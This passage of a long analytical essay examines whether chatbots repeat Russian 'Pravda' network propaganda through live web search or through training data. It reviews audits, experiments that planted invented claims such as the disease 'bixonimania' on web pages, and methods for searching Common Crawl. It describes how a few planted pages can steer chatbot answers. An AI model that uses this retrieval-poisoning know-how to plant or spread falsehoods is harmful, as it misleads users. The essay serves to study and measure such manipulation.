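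The study also cannot address grooming through training data, the version that most alarmed journalists. Links are signs of retrieval, and a claim absorbed in training would usually appear without a Pravda link, as Gemini's false answers did. Those answers might reflect training, invention, agreement with the question, or a page that Gemini read but didn't list. A run with search switched off would have narrowed the possibilities, but the researchers let each chatbot decide whether to search, because that is how most people use them. That was a sensible way to measure what users see, but it means the study found "little evidence" of training effects with a method that was unlikely to detect them.

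### A void does not fill itself

A data void explains why a chatbot had nothing better to cite, but not why there was a false story to cite. The specific prompts came from claims that, according to Alyukov and colleagues, appeared only in pro-Kremlin sources. If nobody had published the Armenian story, Copilot would have had no such page to find, and if reputable outlets had covered it properly, Copilot would probably have cited them. The answer depended on both the data void and the story's publication, so identifying one as a cause doesn't rule out the other.

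The researchers accept that someone may create a void artificially, and they "cannot entirely dismiss" the possibility of a campaign aimed at particular queries. They doubt there was one because Pravda sites translate pro-Kremlin material in bulk, whether or not Western media have covered the subject. They argue that an operation looking for voids would concentrate on niche topics.

This is a reasonable argument about what the operators intended, but a network that reposts everything will fill many data voids without looking for them. Automated translation costs so little that the operators don't need to be selective. The argument also doesn't help much in judging effects, because a page on a topic that few other pages cover can shape a model's answer whatever its publisher intended.

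NewsGuard's own staff had used the same concept. In *‘Data Voids’ Cause AI Models to Spread Russian Disinformation*, co-chief executive Crovitz had blamed gaps in the supply of news, and Sadeghi (2025), in *AI and Data Voids*, described propaganda as exploiting them. The two camps agree about much of the mechanism but disagree about how much Moscow is to blame, and counting citations can't settle that.

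Others have treated data voids as the way grooming works, sometimes too confidently. In October 2025, Maristany de las Casas wrote that hostile states "may be attempting" to influence chatbots by targeting voids. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box US elections* (2026) stated that the institute's earlier research had "demonstrated how" adversarial actors can do this. If that refers to the October 2025 test, the wording is too strong, because the test did not compare topics that a campaign had targeted with topics it had left alone.

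### The researchers' caveats

Alyukov and colleagues call their study small and preliminary, and warn against generalising from it. They argue that the chatbots weren't inventing things, partly because the answers contained no made-up web addresses, which chatbots often produce when they invent. They also don't know the chat windows' default "temperature", the setting that controls how random the answers are.

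The choice of model may matter a lot. In a brief side test from Manchester, 6% of ChatGPT-4o's answers supported false claims, and none of ChatGPT-4o-mini's did. Grok-2 gave no false answers in that test, but its successor, Grok-3, gave false answers 10% of the time on a subset of seven prompts. With so few answers, testing a different pair of models could have noticeably raised or lowered the 5%.

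The study also used only English, on the grounds that English is the network's key language. But a data void can exist in one language and not another. In September 2026, Policy Genome's *Narrative Monitor* recorded the search results behind chatbots' answers to matched questions in several languages. Russian state or state-linked media appeared in the results for 14 of 98 answers in Russian and none of the 98 in English. Policy Genome cautions that a saved search result doesn't prove the model read the page, but the contrast suggests an English-only test could miss much of the problem.

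### Why 5% and 70% can both be right

The Global Disinformation Index, a non-profit that studies how harmful content spreads and makes money, reported a far higher rate in October 2026. It tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on topics that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream outlets ignore. Each model gave 128 answers on contested or false claims, and Claude repeated the claim in 70% of its answers and Mistral in 71%.

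One question was whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. The Global Disinformation Index says it had not. Claude attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry and state media and said it had found no independent confirmation. Mistral once simply answered yes, and over eight attempts its answers ranged from finding no evidence to stating the capture as fact. An answer that attributes the claim and warns about it still counts towards the 70%.

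Alyukov and colleagues counted only answers that confirmed the claim. The closest equivalent in the newer study is answers that repeated the claim and presented it as true. These made up 28% of repeating answers for Claude and 48% for Mistral, or about 20% and 34% of all answers on contested claims. Using the stricter definition closes more than half the gap between 5% and 70%.

The choice of topics probably accounts for much of the rest. The Global Disinformation Index selected its topics because they were data voids. In the earlier study, only five of the 13 prompts came from stories that the researchers thought nobody had debunked. Three others concerned famous falsehoods, and five repeated claims that NewsGuard had just publicised. The models and dates also differ. The wording of the questions may matter, though the Volnoye question is as plain as those in the earlier study. Wording can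 change an error rate this much. In The Decoder's *Mistral's Le Chat spreads Iran war disinformation in 60 percent of leading prompts*, the same ten claims produced errors in 10% of answers to neutral questions and 80% of answers to malicious ones.

Neither rate estimates how often people encounter false claims in everyday use, because that depends on how often they ask about places like Volnoye. If one question in a hundred concerned such a topic, a 70% rate would affect fewer than one answer in a hundred. Alyukov and colleagues are probably right that most users seldom encounter this material, but given the newer figures, their suggestion that a chatbot's safeguards would usually catch it looks optimistic for data voids.

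The Global Disinformation Index also ran a small experiment on the sources, giving Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude from its searches. It compared 34 answers with answers to the same questions asked without the list. Excluded sites appeared in the search results for 30 of the 34 answers without the list and for one with it. The number of answers that agreed with the claim changed little, at 10 of 34 in one condition and 13 in the other.

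This experiment is closer to a counterfactual than anything in the audits, because the model and the questions stayed the same while the suspect pages disappeared. But with only 34 answers in each condition, the margin of error on the difference is roughly 22 points either way, so the experiment could have missed a substantial effect. If the result holds up, the most likely reason is that the same claims still reach chatbots through unblocked sites, as Sadeghi and Blachez warned.

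### Fifty-six invented topics

Unlike these studies, *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (Guerra, Jobe and colleagues, 2026) controlled what was on the web by creating data voids and filling them. The team at New York University Abu Dhabi invented 56 harmless claims, including that small aircraft at the 2026 Singapore Airshow were always red, and published one web page for each. Twenty-five days later, it asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about every claim in a neutral, an excited and a sceptical tone, which produced 504 answers.

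The planted page appeared in 31% of the answers. In 144 of these 156 cases, the answer both used the page's content and linked to it. Fifteen of the pages were on new sites that search engines had to find on their own, and none of those pages appeared. Without them, the rate was 42.3%. Questions that presupposed a conspiracy brought up the planted page least often, perhaps because they made the chatbots more cautious, though Guerra and colleagues say they can't identify the reason.

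An answer can surface the content without confirming its claims, but only 40 of the 149 answers that used the content carried any warning. Warnings appeared in 18 of the 44 such answers to sceptical questions and 8 of the 50 to neutral ones. Neither a sceptical tone nor the choice of chatbot reliably kept the page out of the answer.

This is much stronger evidence of cause than any audit of the Pravda network, because the details on the planted pages existed nowhere else. Before publishing, the team also ran the kind of control the audits lacked, asking ChatGPT about 23 of the 56 topics. It denied 17 and connected the other six with real concepts, and three of those six answers also contained claims with no source. Three in 23 is 13%, but with so few cases the underlying rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 34%.

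The experiment undermines treating data voids and manipulation as competing explanations. Each topic was a void, each page was deliberately planted, and the effect needed both. The experiment supports Alyukov and colleagues on volume, since one page was often enough and a flood of articles would have been unnecessary for any single topic. A flood would still cover more topics. Guerra and colleagues describe the retest in two ways, first as tracing the Kremlin-linked references to data voids rather than flooding, and later as a study of data-void exploits by Kremlin-aligned disinformers.

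The experiment doesn't establish whether well-covered topics are any safer, as the data-void argument also claims. The team had no matching set of well-covered topics, partly because planting falsehoods about something like vaccines would be harder to justify. Its only test of a well-covered topic was a nonsensical claim about acrylic nails tied to the Epstein case, which appeared in one of nine answers. The three general prompts in the 2025 retest therefore remain the main evidence on this question.

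The planted pages were online for less than a month before the test, so their effect almost certainly came through search. Guerra and colleagues took the sites down when the experiment ended. A crawler gathering text for future training could have copied the pages before then, but the experiment measured only what the chatbots fetched.

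## The invented disease bixonimania and the difference between searching and learning

Unlike the pages that Guerra and colleagues planted, an earlier hoax stayed online for about two years, long enough for models to learn from it. In 2024 Almira Osmanovic Thunström, who does medical research at Sweden's University of Gothenburg, worked with her team to invent an eye condition called bixonimania, which supposedly turns the eyelids pink after too much blue light from screens. Within weeks, chatbots were describing it as real. She designed the hoax to show how false text enters a model's training, but the first answers appeared so soon that they almost certainly came from live search.

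### Planting the disease

In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström said she knew that developers build most language models from Common Crawl, and she thought text from a university researcher would look credible to both machines and people. The team therefore invented a researcher and a university for him to work at, and publicised the disease through blogs. They chose a name that any doctor should reject because, as she told To Vima's *Πάσχετε από bixonimania;* (2026), no eye condition would be called a "mania", which is a psychiatric term.

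The team published two blog posts on Medium, then uploaded two papers to a preprint server, where researchers post work that has not been peer-reviewed. The lead author's name, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, means roughly "lying loser". *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (2024) lists him and three other invented researchers as authors, thanks a professor at the Starfleet Academy, and states that "this entire paper is made up". The other preprint, *Bixonimania* (2024), describes a trial on fifty "made-up individuals".

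Chris Stokel-Walker reported the experiment in Nature in April 2026, and many later accounts rely on his report.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 March 2024 | Two posts about bixonimania appear on Medium |
| 13 April 2024 | Copilot and Gemini describe bixonimania as a real condition |
| 26 April 2024 | The server posts the first preprint, which the team submitted on 15 April |
| 27 April 2024 | Perplexity says the condition affects one in 90,000 people |
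| 6 May 2024 | The server posts the second preprint |
| 27 November 2024 | The medical journal Cureus publishes a paper that cites the disease as real |
| March 2026 | Chatbots still give mixed answers; Cureus retracts the paper |
| 7 April 2026 | Nature publishes its report |
| 10 April 2026 | The server withdraws the second preprint |

### What the dates rule out

Copilot and Gemini gave their answers about four weeks after the blog posts and two days before the team submitted its first preprint, so they can only have used the blog posts or whatever else the team had put online. Accounts of the hoax often miss this. *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease*, an article for nurses, presents these two answers as failures to notice the warning signs in the papers, which weren't online yet.

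Four weeks is also too short for training. Many months normally pass between the publication of a web page and the release of a model trained on it. The models behind Copilot and Gemini in April 2024 had almost certainly finished pretraining before anyone had written the word "bixonimania".

Search explains the speed much more easily. Copilot worked through Microsoft's search engine, Bing, and chatbots were already using very new pages. In February 2024, minutes after Miley Cyrus won her first Grammy, a writer for GZERO Media asked Perplexity whether she had won one. Perplexity answered correctly and cited news stories that had just appeared.

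Perplexity's figure of one in 90,000 looks like further evidence of search, because the first preprint gives the same figure and went online the day before Perplexity answered. Perplexity did not necessarily use the preprint, since one of the Medium posts asked in its title how many people suffer from bixonimania and may have given the figure six weeks earlier. Either source would have been too recent to be in the model's training data.

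Osmanovic Thunström told Scientific American that she noticed "immediately" that the models had picked up the blogs and preprints, and she concluded that no filter had stopped them. The speed undermines that conclusion for training. Developers' filters for pretraining data can't have failed in April 2024, because no developer could have put the posts through them and released the resulting model by then. The answers do show that search tools passed on an unreliable page without an adequate check. She mentions that chatbots take in information from the web in real time, but doesn't distinguish this from training.

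### What an invented word can prove

Most false claims are poor probes because a model could have picked them up from many sources. But nobody had used the word "bixonimania" before March 2024, so a chatbot that offers it unprompted must have got it, directly or indirectly, from the hoax. In the notation of the opening section, *p₀* is effectively zero, and a second model trained without the text is unnecessary.

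That advantage disappears when the question contains the word. Asked "What is bixonimania?", a model that has never encountered it may still invent a plausible description. On 13 April, Copilot answered that "Bixonimania is indeed an intriguing and relatively rare condition". Nothing in that answer is specific to the hoax, since almost any unfamiliar disease is likely to be rare. Gemini's answer is better evidence that the chatbot had found a planted page, because it linked the condition to excessive blue light, which the name does not suggest. But Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* reports that some prompts named the disease and others asked about eyelid discolouration from blue light. If Gemini's prompt mentioned both the name and the light, its answer may have added very little to the prompt.

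The best evidence comes from conversations in which Osmanovic Thunström described only symptoms. She told Scientific American that the chatbot first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies. When she ruled these out, it asked whether she had been spending time in front of a screen. She said yes and mentioned blue-light glasses, and after several other conditions it suggested bixonimania. The chatbot can't just have been agreeing with her, because she hadn't supplied the name. But she led the conversation towards it, and she doesn't say how often the name came up or how many attempts it took. The headline of the article for nurses says that ChatGPT diagnosed the disease "to Thousands", but the text gives no evidence for that number.

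A better test would look for planted details that a model is unlikely to guess. Both preprints give the wavelength of blue light as 500–700 nanometres, but that range runs from green to red, and blue light is below about 500. A chatbot that linked bixonimania to blue light of 500–700 nanometres would almost certainly have taken the error from the preprints or from something that copied them. The prevalence figure is nearly as useful for this test, although news stories have now repeated it.

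The jokes in the papers are less useful for judging what a chatbot had read. Neither abstract mentions that the disease is fictional. The admissions come later, in the methods, results and conclusions. A search tool that passed only the abstract to the model would have left out the plainest warnings, so a chatbot that repeated the claim had not necessarily read "this entire paper is made up" and ignored it.

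### Whether any model learned the word

By 2026, the posts and preprints had been online for about two years, and models released in that time could have trained on them. Cureus, a peer-reviewed journal, had also published a paper that treated the disease as real. In *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*, Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra (2024) studied dark circles around the eyes in 250 patients in India and found that those with more severe cases spent more time in front of screens. To help explain this, they wrote that bixonimania was "an emerging form" of the condition linked to blue light. Cureus retracted the paper in March 2026.

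Osmanovic Thunström believes that this citation made language models more likely to treat the disease as real. That is plausible, because search engines and developers' filters may favour a medical journal over a blog. But nobody seems to have asked the same chatbot the same questions before and after the paper appeared. The paper also complicates any later test, because a chatbot could now find information about the disease without using any page the team wrote.

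Straight Arrow News' *The truth behind a medical condition that never existed*, citing Nature, reports that Perplexity described bixonimania in March 2026 as an emerging disease, while ChatGPT called it probably made-up or fringe. Either answer could have come from search or from training. Perplexity's "emerging" resembles Banchhor and colleagues' wording, but the first preprint also says the disorder "has emerged" as a topic of interest, and the word is common in medical writing.

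Shortly after Nature's report, Straight Arrow News asked Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT about dark circles and sore, itchy eyes, and none of them mentioned bixonimania. Asked directly whether the symptoms could be bixonimania, all three answered that the disease wasn't real. These answers don't establish whether the models had learned the word. They may have learned it but treated the disease as an unlikely diagnosis, or they may have found the new articles exposing the hoax. A model that had never seen the word might also have answered that no such disease exists.

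None of these published answers establishes that a model learned bixonimania in training. It would be somewhat surprising if one had learned it well from the original material, because the team published only a handful of documents, while the laboratory experiments mentioned earlier used about 250 to plant narrow behaviours in models. Osmanovic Thunström expected too few mentions for even the name to show up. But copies on other sites may have raised the number, and models associate a few facts with a very rare word more easily than with a common one, so learning is possible.

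### The hot dog champion

In February 2026 Thomas Germain, a technology journalist at the BBC, ran a similar test that leaves much less doubt about the mechanism. He posted an article called "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs" on his personal website and ranked himself first, citing an invented championship in South Dakota. He says in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that Google and ChatGPT were repeating the claim within 24 hours. Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026) adds that the article took him 20 minutes to write and that Claude did not repeat the claim.

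A day is far too short for the chatbots to have learned the claim in training, so it must have reached them through search. Germain's question was also a better test than one that names an invented disease. Asking who is the best hot-dog-eating tech journalist assumes that such people exist, but it doesn't include his name, which a model would be very unlikely to guess.

The answers changed again after Germain revealed the hoax. Gizmodo found that Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, now said that no prominent tech journalists were known for competitive hot dog eating. ChatGPT also seemed to have dropped the claim. Search could explain these changes too, since articles about the hoax were now online alongside the original page, though the companies may also have intervened by hand. A reader quoted a Grok answer that called Germain the "self-proclaimed" champion and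 described his article as a deliberate fake. The reader was commenting on a post by the security expert Bruce Schneier, *Poisoning AI Training Data* (2026), whose title wrongly attributes the effect to training data.

### How to tell search from training

Germain could rule out training from speed alone because he checked within a day, before any developer could have trained on the new claim. If a chatbot repeats a claim two years after publication, it may have learned the claim in training or found it through search, which still works on old pages. Comparing successive versions of a model can help to date a change in those cases. Stated knowledge cutoffs also help, but they are approximate, and post-training may introduce newer text.

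The most direct test is to ask the same question many times with search on and many times with it off. If the planted details appear only with search on, search is the likely explanation. If they also appear with search off, the model has probably learned them, provided the setting really disables search. A chat window may also draw on saved memories of earlier conversations, uploaded files or the operator's standing instructions, so the tester should use a fresh account with nothing stored.

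With search off, the absence of the word "bixonimania" is weaker evidence than its presence. If the word appears in none of 60 answers, its true rate could still be as high as about 5%. A model may also have learned a fact but produce it only in response to closely related questions, so the tester should vary the questions, from ones that describe only the symptoms to ones that name the disease. Questions that use the name need controls with other invented, unpublished names, to show how often the model makes up a disease.

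**Access through an API without tools** gives the tester more control. The developer's programming interface usually lets a customer choose a model version and leave out web search, which removes most routes by which fresh pages can reach the model. Outsiders still depend on the company's description of what its servers do. FDD's comparison also showed that a chatbot's sources can differ between the API and the chat window, so finding no effect through the API doesn't show that the public product is unaffected.

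Search can be hidden, when the software fetches pages without showing that it has done so, or cached, when it uses stored copies, sometimes long after the originals have changed. A simple check is to ask, under the same settings, about a minor event from that morning, much as GZERO Media did with the Grammys. A correct and specific answer suggests that the system has access to fresh pages. A wrong answer doesn't rule out search, because some chatbots search only when the question seems to need it, and old stored pages wouldn't contain the morning's news.

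A chatbot's citations can identify the page behind an answer, but they can't reliably rule out that the answer came from training. A chatbot may cite a page it fetched but take the substance of its answer from its weights, and it may read a page without citing it. The best sign that an answer came from a cited page is that it repeats a peculiar detail from that page, such as the wrong wavelengths. To Vima and Smithsonian magazine quote the answers from April 2024 without listing the answers' sources, so readers can't make that comparison.

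**Removing the page and asking again** is closer to an experiment, because the tester changes the web and leaves the chatbot alone. If the claim soon disappears from the answers, the chatbot was probably getting it from search. If the claim remains, the chatbot may have learned it, but it may also be using a cached copy or another site that repeats the claim, among other possibilities. The tester should also ask unrelated questions before and after the removal to help detect whether the company has updated the whole product.

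Bixonimania was a poor, accidental version of this test. The server withdrew *Bixonimania* on 10 April 2026, but Nature had exposed the hoax three days earlier, and the Cureus paper had been retracted shortly before that. A change in the answers that month could have come from the removal of the fake papers or from the reporting of the hoax. The withdrawal notice also leaves the title and the invented authors' names online, where a search engine can still find them.

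Running a model offline rules out hidden search. Anyone with powerful enough hardware can do this with models whose developers publish the weights. If such a model associates bixonimania with pink eyelids and the wrong wavelengths, without any of this in the question, it has learned these details. The result applies only to that model, not to ChatGPT or Gemini, whose developers keep the weights private and may have used different data. A model that doesn't mention the details may still have learned them, since post-training can suppress something that the base model would produce.

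Researchers could probably still run this test on bixonimania, but only on some models. Models with training cutoffs before March 2024 can't have the word in their training data, so they are useful controls. Those with cutoffs after April 2026 may have learned it from articles about the hoax. The models in between are the informative ones, because their training data could include the blog posts, the preprints and the Cureus paper but not Nature's report. A researcher could ask several of them about bixonimania and a set of unpublished invented diseases, and count how many planted details they reproduce. Nobody appears to have published such a test. A positive result would show that a few fake pages and one careless citation were enough for a model to learn a disease. Inventing many claims and publishing a randomly chosen half would give a firmer estimate of how often that happens.

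## Searching Common Crawl for Pravda and Russian state media

The tests for bixonimania look for traces of a text in a model. An auditor can also check whether the text was in the training data. Companies that make commercial chatbots keep their training corpora private, but many corpora draw on Common Crawl, which anyone can search, and a few developers publish everything they train on. Two audits have searched Common Crawl for the Pravda network. One found 37 pages at the end of 2024, and the other found nearly two million for that year. The audits covered different languages, but the larger count probably also includes unrelated newspapers that share the network's name.

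### Searching by address

Common Crawl publishes a new crawl about once a month, each with roughly 2 billion pages. An index lists each captured page's address, capture date and storage location. Auditors can query the index through Athena, Amazon's service for searching large tables, and get every capture from a particular site within moments.

The search takes little compute because it never opens the pages, so it can't show what they contain. It finds many of the Chinese Glassbridge sites in the archive, but the stored pages that DFRLab checked had no article text.

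An address search also covers only the sites on the auditor's list. It misses a Pravda story copied to a blog or pasted into the comments on an unrelated site. A result of zero is more informative, at least about the listed sites. In *Common Crawl*, Santilli describes searching for a set of known domains and finding none. His working theory is that the crawler never reached them.

### Searching by phrase

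Searching the text itself is harder, because reading trillions of words for every query would take far too long. The usual solution is a suffix array, a list of every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. All occurrences of a phrase are therefore next to each other in the list. The software finds the first and last of them by repeatedly halving the part of the list it has to search. Each of these two searches takes about log₂ *N* steps for a corpus of *N* tokens, or about 42 steps for 4.6 trillion tokens.

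*Infini-gram* (2024) describes a search engine built this way, which counts how often any phrase occurs and retrieves the documents containing it. Its index is very large, at seven bytes per token. In *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) used a compressed index only 44% the size of the text. They indexed two open training corpora, the Pile and DCLM-baseline, and three Common Crawl releases from January to March 2025. They also run a public search page. The three releases total 28 terabytes, out of about 1,000 in the whole archive, and the group estimates that indexing the rest would take one machine more than three years.

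*What's In My Big Data?* (2023) describes a third system, WIMBD, which searches text, counts documents by domain and counts duplicated passages. The domain counts are useful here because they show which sites a total comes from.

A single phrase is a crude probe, since a copyist may have changed that sentence and left the rest alone. Xu and colleagues measured overlap more carefully when they looked for exam questions that had leaked into web crawls, and the same method would work for propaganda. The auditor cuts an article into overlapping pieces of 50 characters, each starting one word after the last, and calculates

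η = (pieces that occur at least once in the corpus) / (all pieces)

Xu and colleagues called a text "dirty" if η was at least 80% and "clean" if it was below 20%. A lightly edited copy would still score high, because only the pieces that overlap an edit fail to match, but a thorough paraphrase would score close to zero. Other researchers have used text matching to look for Chinese state media in CulturaX, an open multilingual corpus.

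Corpus builders, like propagandists, paraphrase text. *Nemotron-CC* (Su, Kong and colleagues, 2024) describes a corpus that NVIDIA built from English pages in Common Crawl. Of its 6.3 trillion tokens, 1.9 trillion are machine-written versions of the original pages. Some of these are low-quality pages that a model rewrote in the style of Wikipedia to remove noise and errors. A false claim could survive that process even if none of the original phrases did, and it would probably read better.

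The two kinds of search therefore miss different things.

| Where the story appears | Search by address | Search by phrase |
|---|---|---|
| On a known site in the network | Finds it | Finds it |
| Copied word for word to another site | Misses it | Finds it |
| Paraphrased on another site | Misses it | Misses it, or finds fragments |
| Translated on a known site in the network | Finds it | Misses it unless the auditor searches in that language |
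| On a known site that loads its text with JavaScript | Counts the page, although the text is absent | Finds nothing |

### Tracing an answer back to the corpus

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that works in the opposite direction, starting from a model's answer. It is built for the OLMo models of the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory that publishes its training data. For one of these models, OLMoTrace searches 3.2 billion documents in about four and a half seconds. It finds every stretch of the answer that occurs word for word in the data and keeps those made up of the rarest words. For each one, it then retrieves up to ten documents and ranks them by how closely they match the question and the answer.

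If an OLMo model answered that Zelensky had banned Truth Social, the tool could show which documents contain that wording. Some might be fact-checks that quote the claim to refute it. Liu and colleagues warn against concluding that the matched documents caused the answer. If a phrase occurs in more than ten documents, the tool picks ten at random, so a propaganda site may be missing from the results even if its pages in the corpus contain the phrase.

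The highlighting can also mislead. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) points out that OLMoTrace merges overlapping matches, so a long highlighted passage may not appear in any document. An answer could therefore look like a recitation when its matches come from two unrelated pages.

Rewording a text can fairly easily prevent OLMoTrace from finding its source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested the tool on code with renamed variables. For passages longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored 30 to 45 points below a rival method at ranking the true source near the top. The renaming broke each passage into short fragments that many documents shared. Replacing words throughout a Pravda article would probably have the same effect, although news stories aren't code.

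### Thirty-seven pages, then 40,000

DFRLab's April 2026 audit searched Common Crawl by web address. The archive held 37 pages from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. DFRLab thinks the number grew because the crawler had come to rate the site more highly.

Part of the increase may be due to the network's move to a new domain. The English site that VIGINUM's *Portal Kombat* (2024) examined had been running at pravda-en.com since the summer of 2023. DFRLab's *Russia's so-called "Pravda" network expands worldwide* (2025) reports that the operators began moving their sites to a single domain, news-pravda.com, in the autumn of 2024. The 2026 audit names only the newer domain. If the researchers searched for nothing else, the 37 would leave out anything that Common Crawl had stored under the old one. Searching for both domains would show whether the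 move explains part of the increase.

Some of the growth is surely real. ISD's *Link by link* (2025) found that hundreds of web pages link to the network's articles, and crawlers tend to visit sites more often when others link to them. The network also publishes a sitemap, a list of its pages that helps crawlers find them. DFRLab says the sitemap partly explains how the network got into the archive. Ordinary news sites publish sitemaps too, so having one is poor evidence that the operators had language models in mind.

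Forty thousand pages is also a tiny share of the archive. If they all came from one monthly crawl of 2 billion pages, they would make up 20 in every million. If they were spread over a year of such crawls, they would make up fewer than two in every million. DFRLab doesn't say whether it counted distinct articles or repeated captures of the same ones. It calls the figure "paltry" beside the whole archive, but still concludes that the material will "almost certainly skew" future models' output about Russian foreign policy.

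That is possible, but the count doesn't establish it. The network might supply a large share of the English text about an obscure village or laboratory even if its share of the whole archive is negligible, and earlier studies of data voids suggest that such topics are the ones to worry about. DFRLab did not measure the network's share on any topic. An auditor could start with Infini-gram mini, whose index covers Common Crawl's releases from early 2025, when the crawler was already collecting more Pravda pages. They could search for the people and places named in a sample of Pravda stories and see who else had written about them. Nobody appears to have published such a search.

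The count also covers only one language. *Introducing our new Pravda network dataset* (Nelly P., 2026) reports that CheckFirst, a company that has tracked the network with DFRLab, has now collected more than 15 million of the network's articles in 47 languages. DFRLab expects the effect on models to be clearer outside English, where there is less other text to outweigh the propaganda. This is a reasonable guess, but the audit did not test it.

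Developers can also exclude the whole network. *TildeOpen LLM* describes removing domains under EU sanctions, including the Pravda network's, from the training data. For a model built this way, the number of Pravda pages in Common Crawl hardly matters, although the same stories may still enter the training data through other sites.

### The newspapers called Pravda

Nicolo Brandizzi, who works on training data for language models, reports far larger numbers in *The Digital Poisoners*. He first searched Common Crawl for addresses containing "pravda". He then searched 29.1 billion documents for 306 domains, which he had compiled from DFRLab's work and a report by the security company Recorded Future. He counted 3,783 matches for 2013, 879,992 for 2020 and 1,966,501 for 2024, and described the material as propaganda.

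A search for "pravda" can return unrelated publications, because the word means "truth" in Russian and several other Slavic languages and many publications use it as a name. EDMO's *Russian disinformation network “Pravda” grew bigger in the EU* (2024), a report by a European network of fact-checkers, warns that other outlets called Pravda, including one in EDMO's own network, are unrelated to the Russian operation.

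Brandizzi doesn't say whether his list excluded these outlets, but the dates and languages of the matches strongly suggest that it did not. Of the 193 sites that VIGINUM identified, only five had "pravda" in their names, and those five began publishing in 2023. The network's older sites, some dating from 2013, had names like piter-news.net and mostly carried apolitical local news for Russian and Ukrainian readers. These older sites could account for some of the early matches, but not the Slovak ones.

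Slovak makes up 33.57% of Brandizzi's matches, but the network's Slovak site did not start until March 2024, according to EDMO. If the language shares apply to all his matches, the three years he lists would include more than 950,000 Slovak documents. The Slovak site would have had to supply nearly all of them in nine months, while DFRLab counted 37 pages from the network's English site in the archive. A much simpler explanation is that these matches come from Pravda, a major Slovak daily newspaper with a busy website.

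The other large groups fit the same explanation. Ukrainian accounts for 34.11% of the matches, and Ukrainska Pravda, an independent news site that has covered Ukrainian politics since 2000, publishes in Ukrainian. If the matches include its articles, then reports exposing Russian disinformation were counted as Russian disinformation. Portuguese accounts for another 9.37%, and Pravda.ru, a Russian nationalist news site founded in 1999, has a Portuguese edition. Its articles may well be propaganda, but it is a different publication with different owners.

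Brandizzi partly acknowledges the problem in a footnote. He compared the documents with phrases such as "Nazi regime in Kyiv" and judged that about 2.68% were "hardcore propaganda". For 2024, that would be about 53,000 documents out of nearly two million. Even this figure is uncertain, because the comparison may not distinguish a Ukrainian report that quotes a Kremlin slogan from a document that endorses it, and it may miss subtler propaganda.

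He also searched NVIDIA's Nemotron corpus, which sorts documents by quality. He found 6,920 matches in the low-quality partition, or 2 documents per million, and 21,998 in the high-quality one, or 30 per million. Other writers could easily take these figures as a measure of how much Pravda material gets through a developer's filters. Brandizzi sees the higher rate as a sign that the filters struggle to recognise subtle propaganda.

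Professional newspapers would produce the same pattern, since quality filters are supposed to favour well-written articles. The version that Su and colleagues describe contains only English text, and its last crawl dates from July 2024, four months before DFRLab found 37 pages from the network's English site. If Brandizzi searched that version, the site is unlikely to have supplied many of the 28,918 documents, even allowing for pages under its old address. Ukrainska Pravda and Pravda.ru have both published in English for much longer.

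Taken at face value, the rates are also far below the share that worries Brandizzi. He asks readers to imagine that 0.1% of a model's training data consistently linked Ukraine with Nazism. Thirty documents per million is 0.003%, about 33 times less, so his argument from a 0.1% share does not apply to the corpus he searched. The low share doesn't show that the material is harmless, because laboratory experiments suggest that a small number of documents can sometimes be enough to have an effect.

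He could clear up most of this by publishing the number of matches for each domain. Readers could then exclude the newspapers and any matches dated before a site joined the network.

### Where the DFRLab audit stops

DFRLab ran its memorisation test on Llama 3.1 405B Base partly because few base models of that size are public. The model's knowledge cutoff is December 2023, and most Pravda articles appeared later. The researchers say they could not evaluate how much Pravda material language models have memorised.

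Some early articles could have been tested, since VIGINUM counted 152,464 on the five "pravda" sites by 19 September 2023. But DFRLab reports no test of them, and with so few Pravda pages in the archive a year later, a test might well have found nothing. The audit therefore provides no evidence about whether Pravda text changed any model.

In its introduction, DFRLab states that training data "has already been compromised", and its first examples are the Pravda network, Glassbridge and RT. For Pravda, the audit shows only that Common Crawl contains its pages. For RT, it shows that Llama almost certainly trained on the text of at least one false story. Most readers will take "compromised" to mean more than this. RT is a large, openly state-funded broadcaster, so one would expect a model trained on much of the public web to have trained on some of its articles. DFRLab did not test whether training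 on them changed the model's answers.

### What a recited article proves

Llama's continuation of the RT article about biological laboratories is strong evidence of exposure because long passages are so hard to guess. If a model that had never seen an article chose the right next token with probability *q* each time, its chance of reproducing *n* tokens in a row would be roughly *qⁿ*. Even if *q* were 0.5, the chance of getting 100 tokens right would be less than one in 10²⁹. For a stock phrase of ten tokens with *q* = 0.9, the chance is about one in three, so short or formulaic matches prove very little.

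RT articles published after December 2023 would be a good control, because they can't have been in Llama's training data. If Llama never reproduced more than a few words of those, the long match on the earlier article would be even more convincing. DFRLab reports no such control and doesn't say how many articles it tried from each outlet, so the one article Llama reproduced might be the only success in two attempts or in five hundred.

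The test can't identify which site the model learned the wording from. DFRLab found 17 captures of the RT article in Common Crawl and thinks this repetition is probably why Llama could recite it. But bloggers and aggregators often republish RT's articles, so a phrase search might find many more copies on sites that the researchers never considered.

DFRLab's other main example has the same weakness. Llama reproduced, almost word for word, a March 2023 press release from China's state broadcaster CGTN about "The Legacy of War", its documentary on the Iraq War. Glassbridge's sites carry paid press releases that don't depend on JavaScript, so crawlers can read them. DFRLab presents this one as further evidence that models had ingested Glassbridge material. But PR Newswire, a large commercial distribution service, also carried the release, so Llama could have learned it there or from any other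 site that received it.

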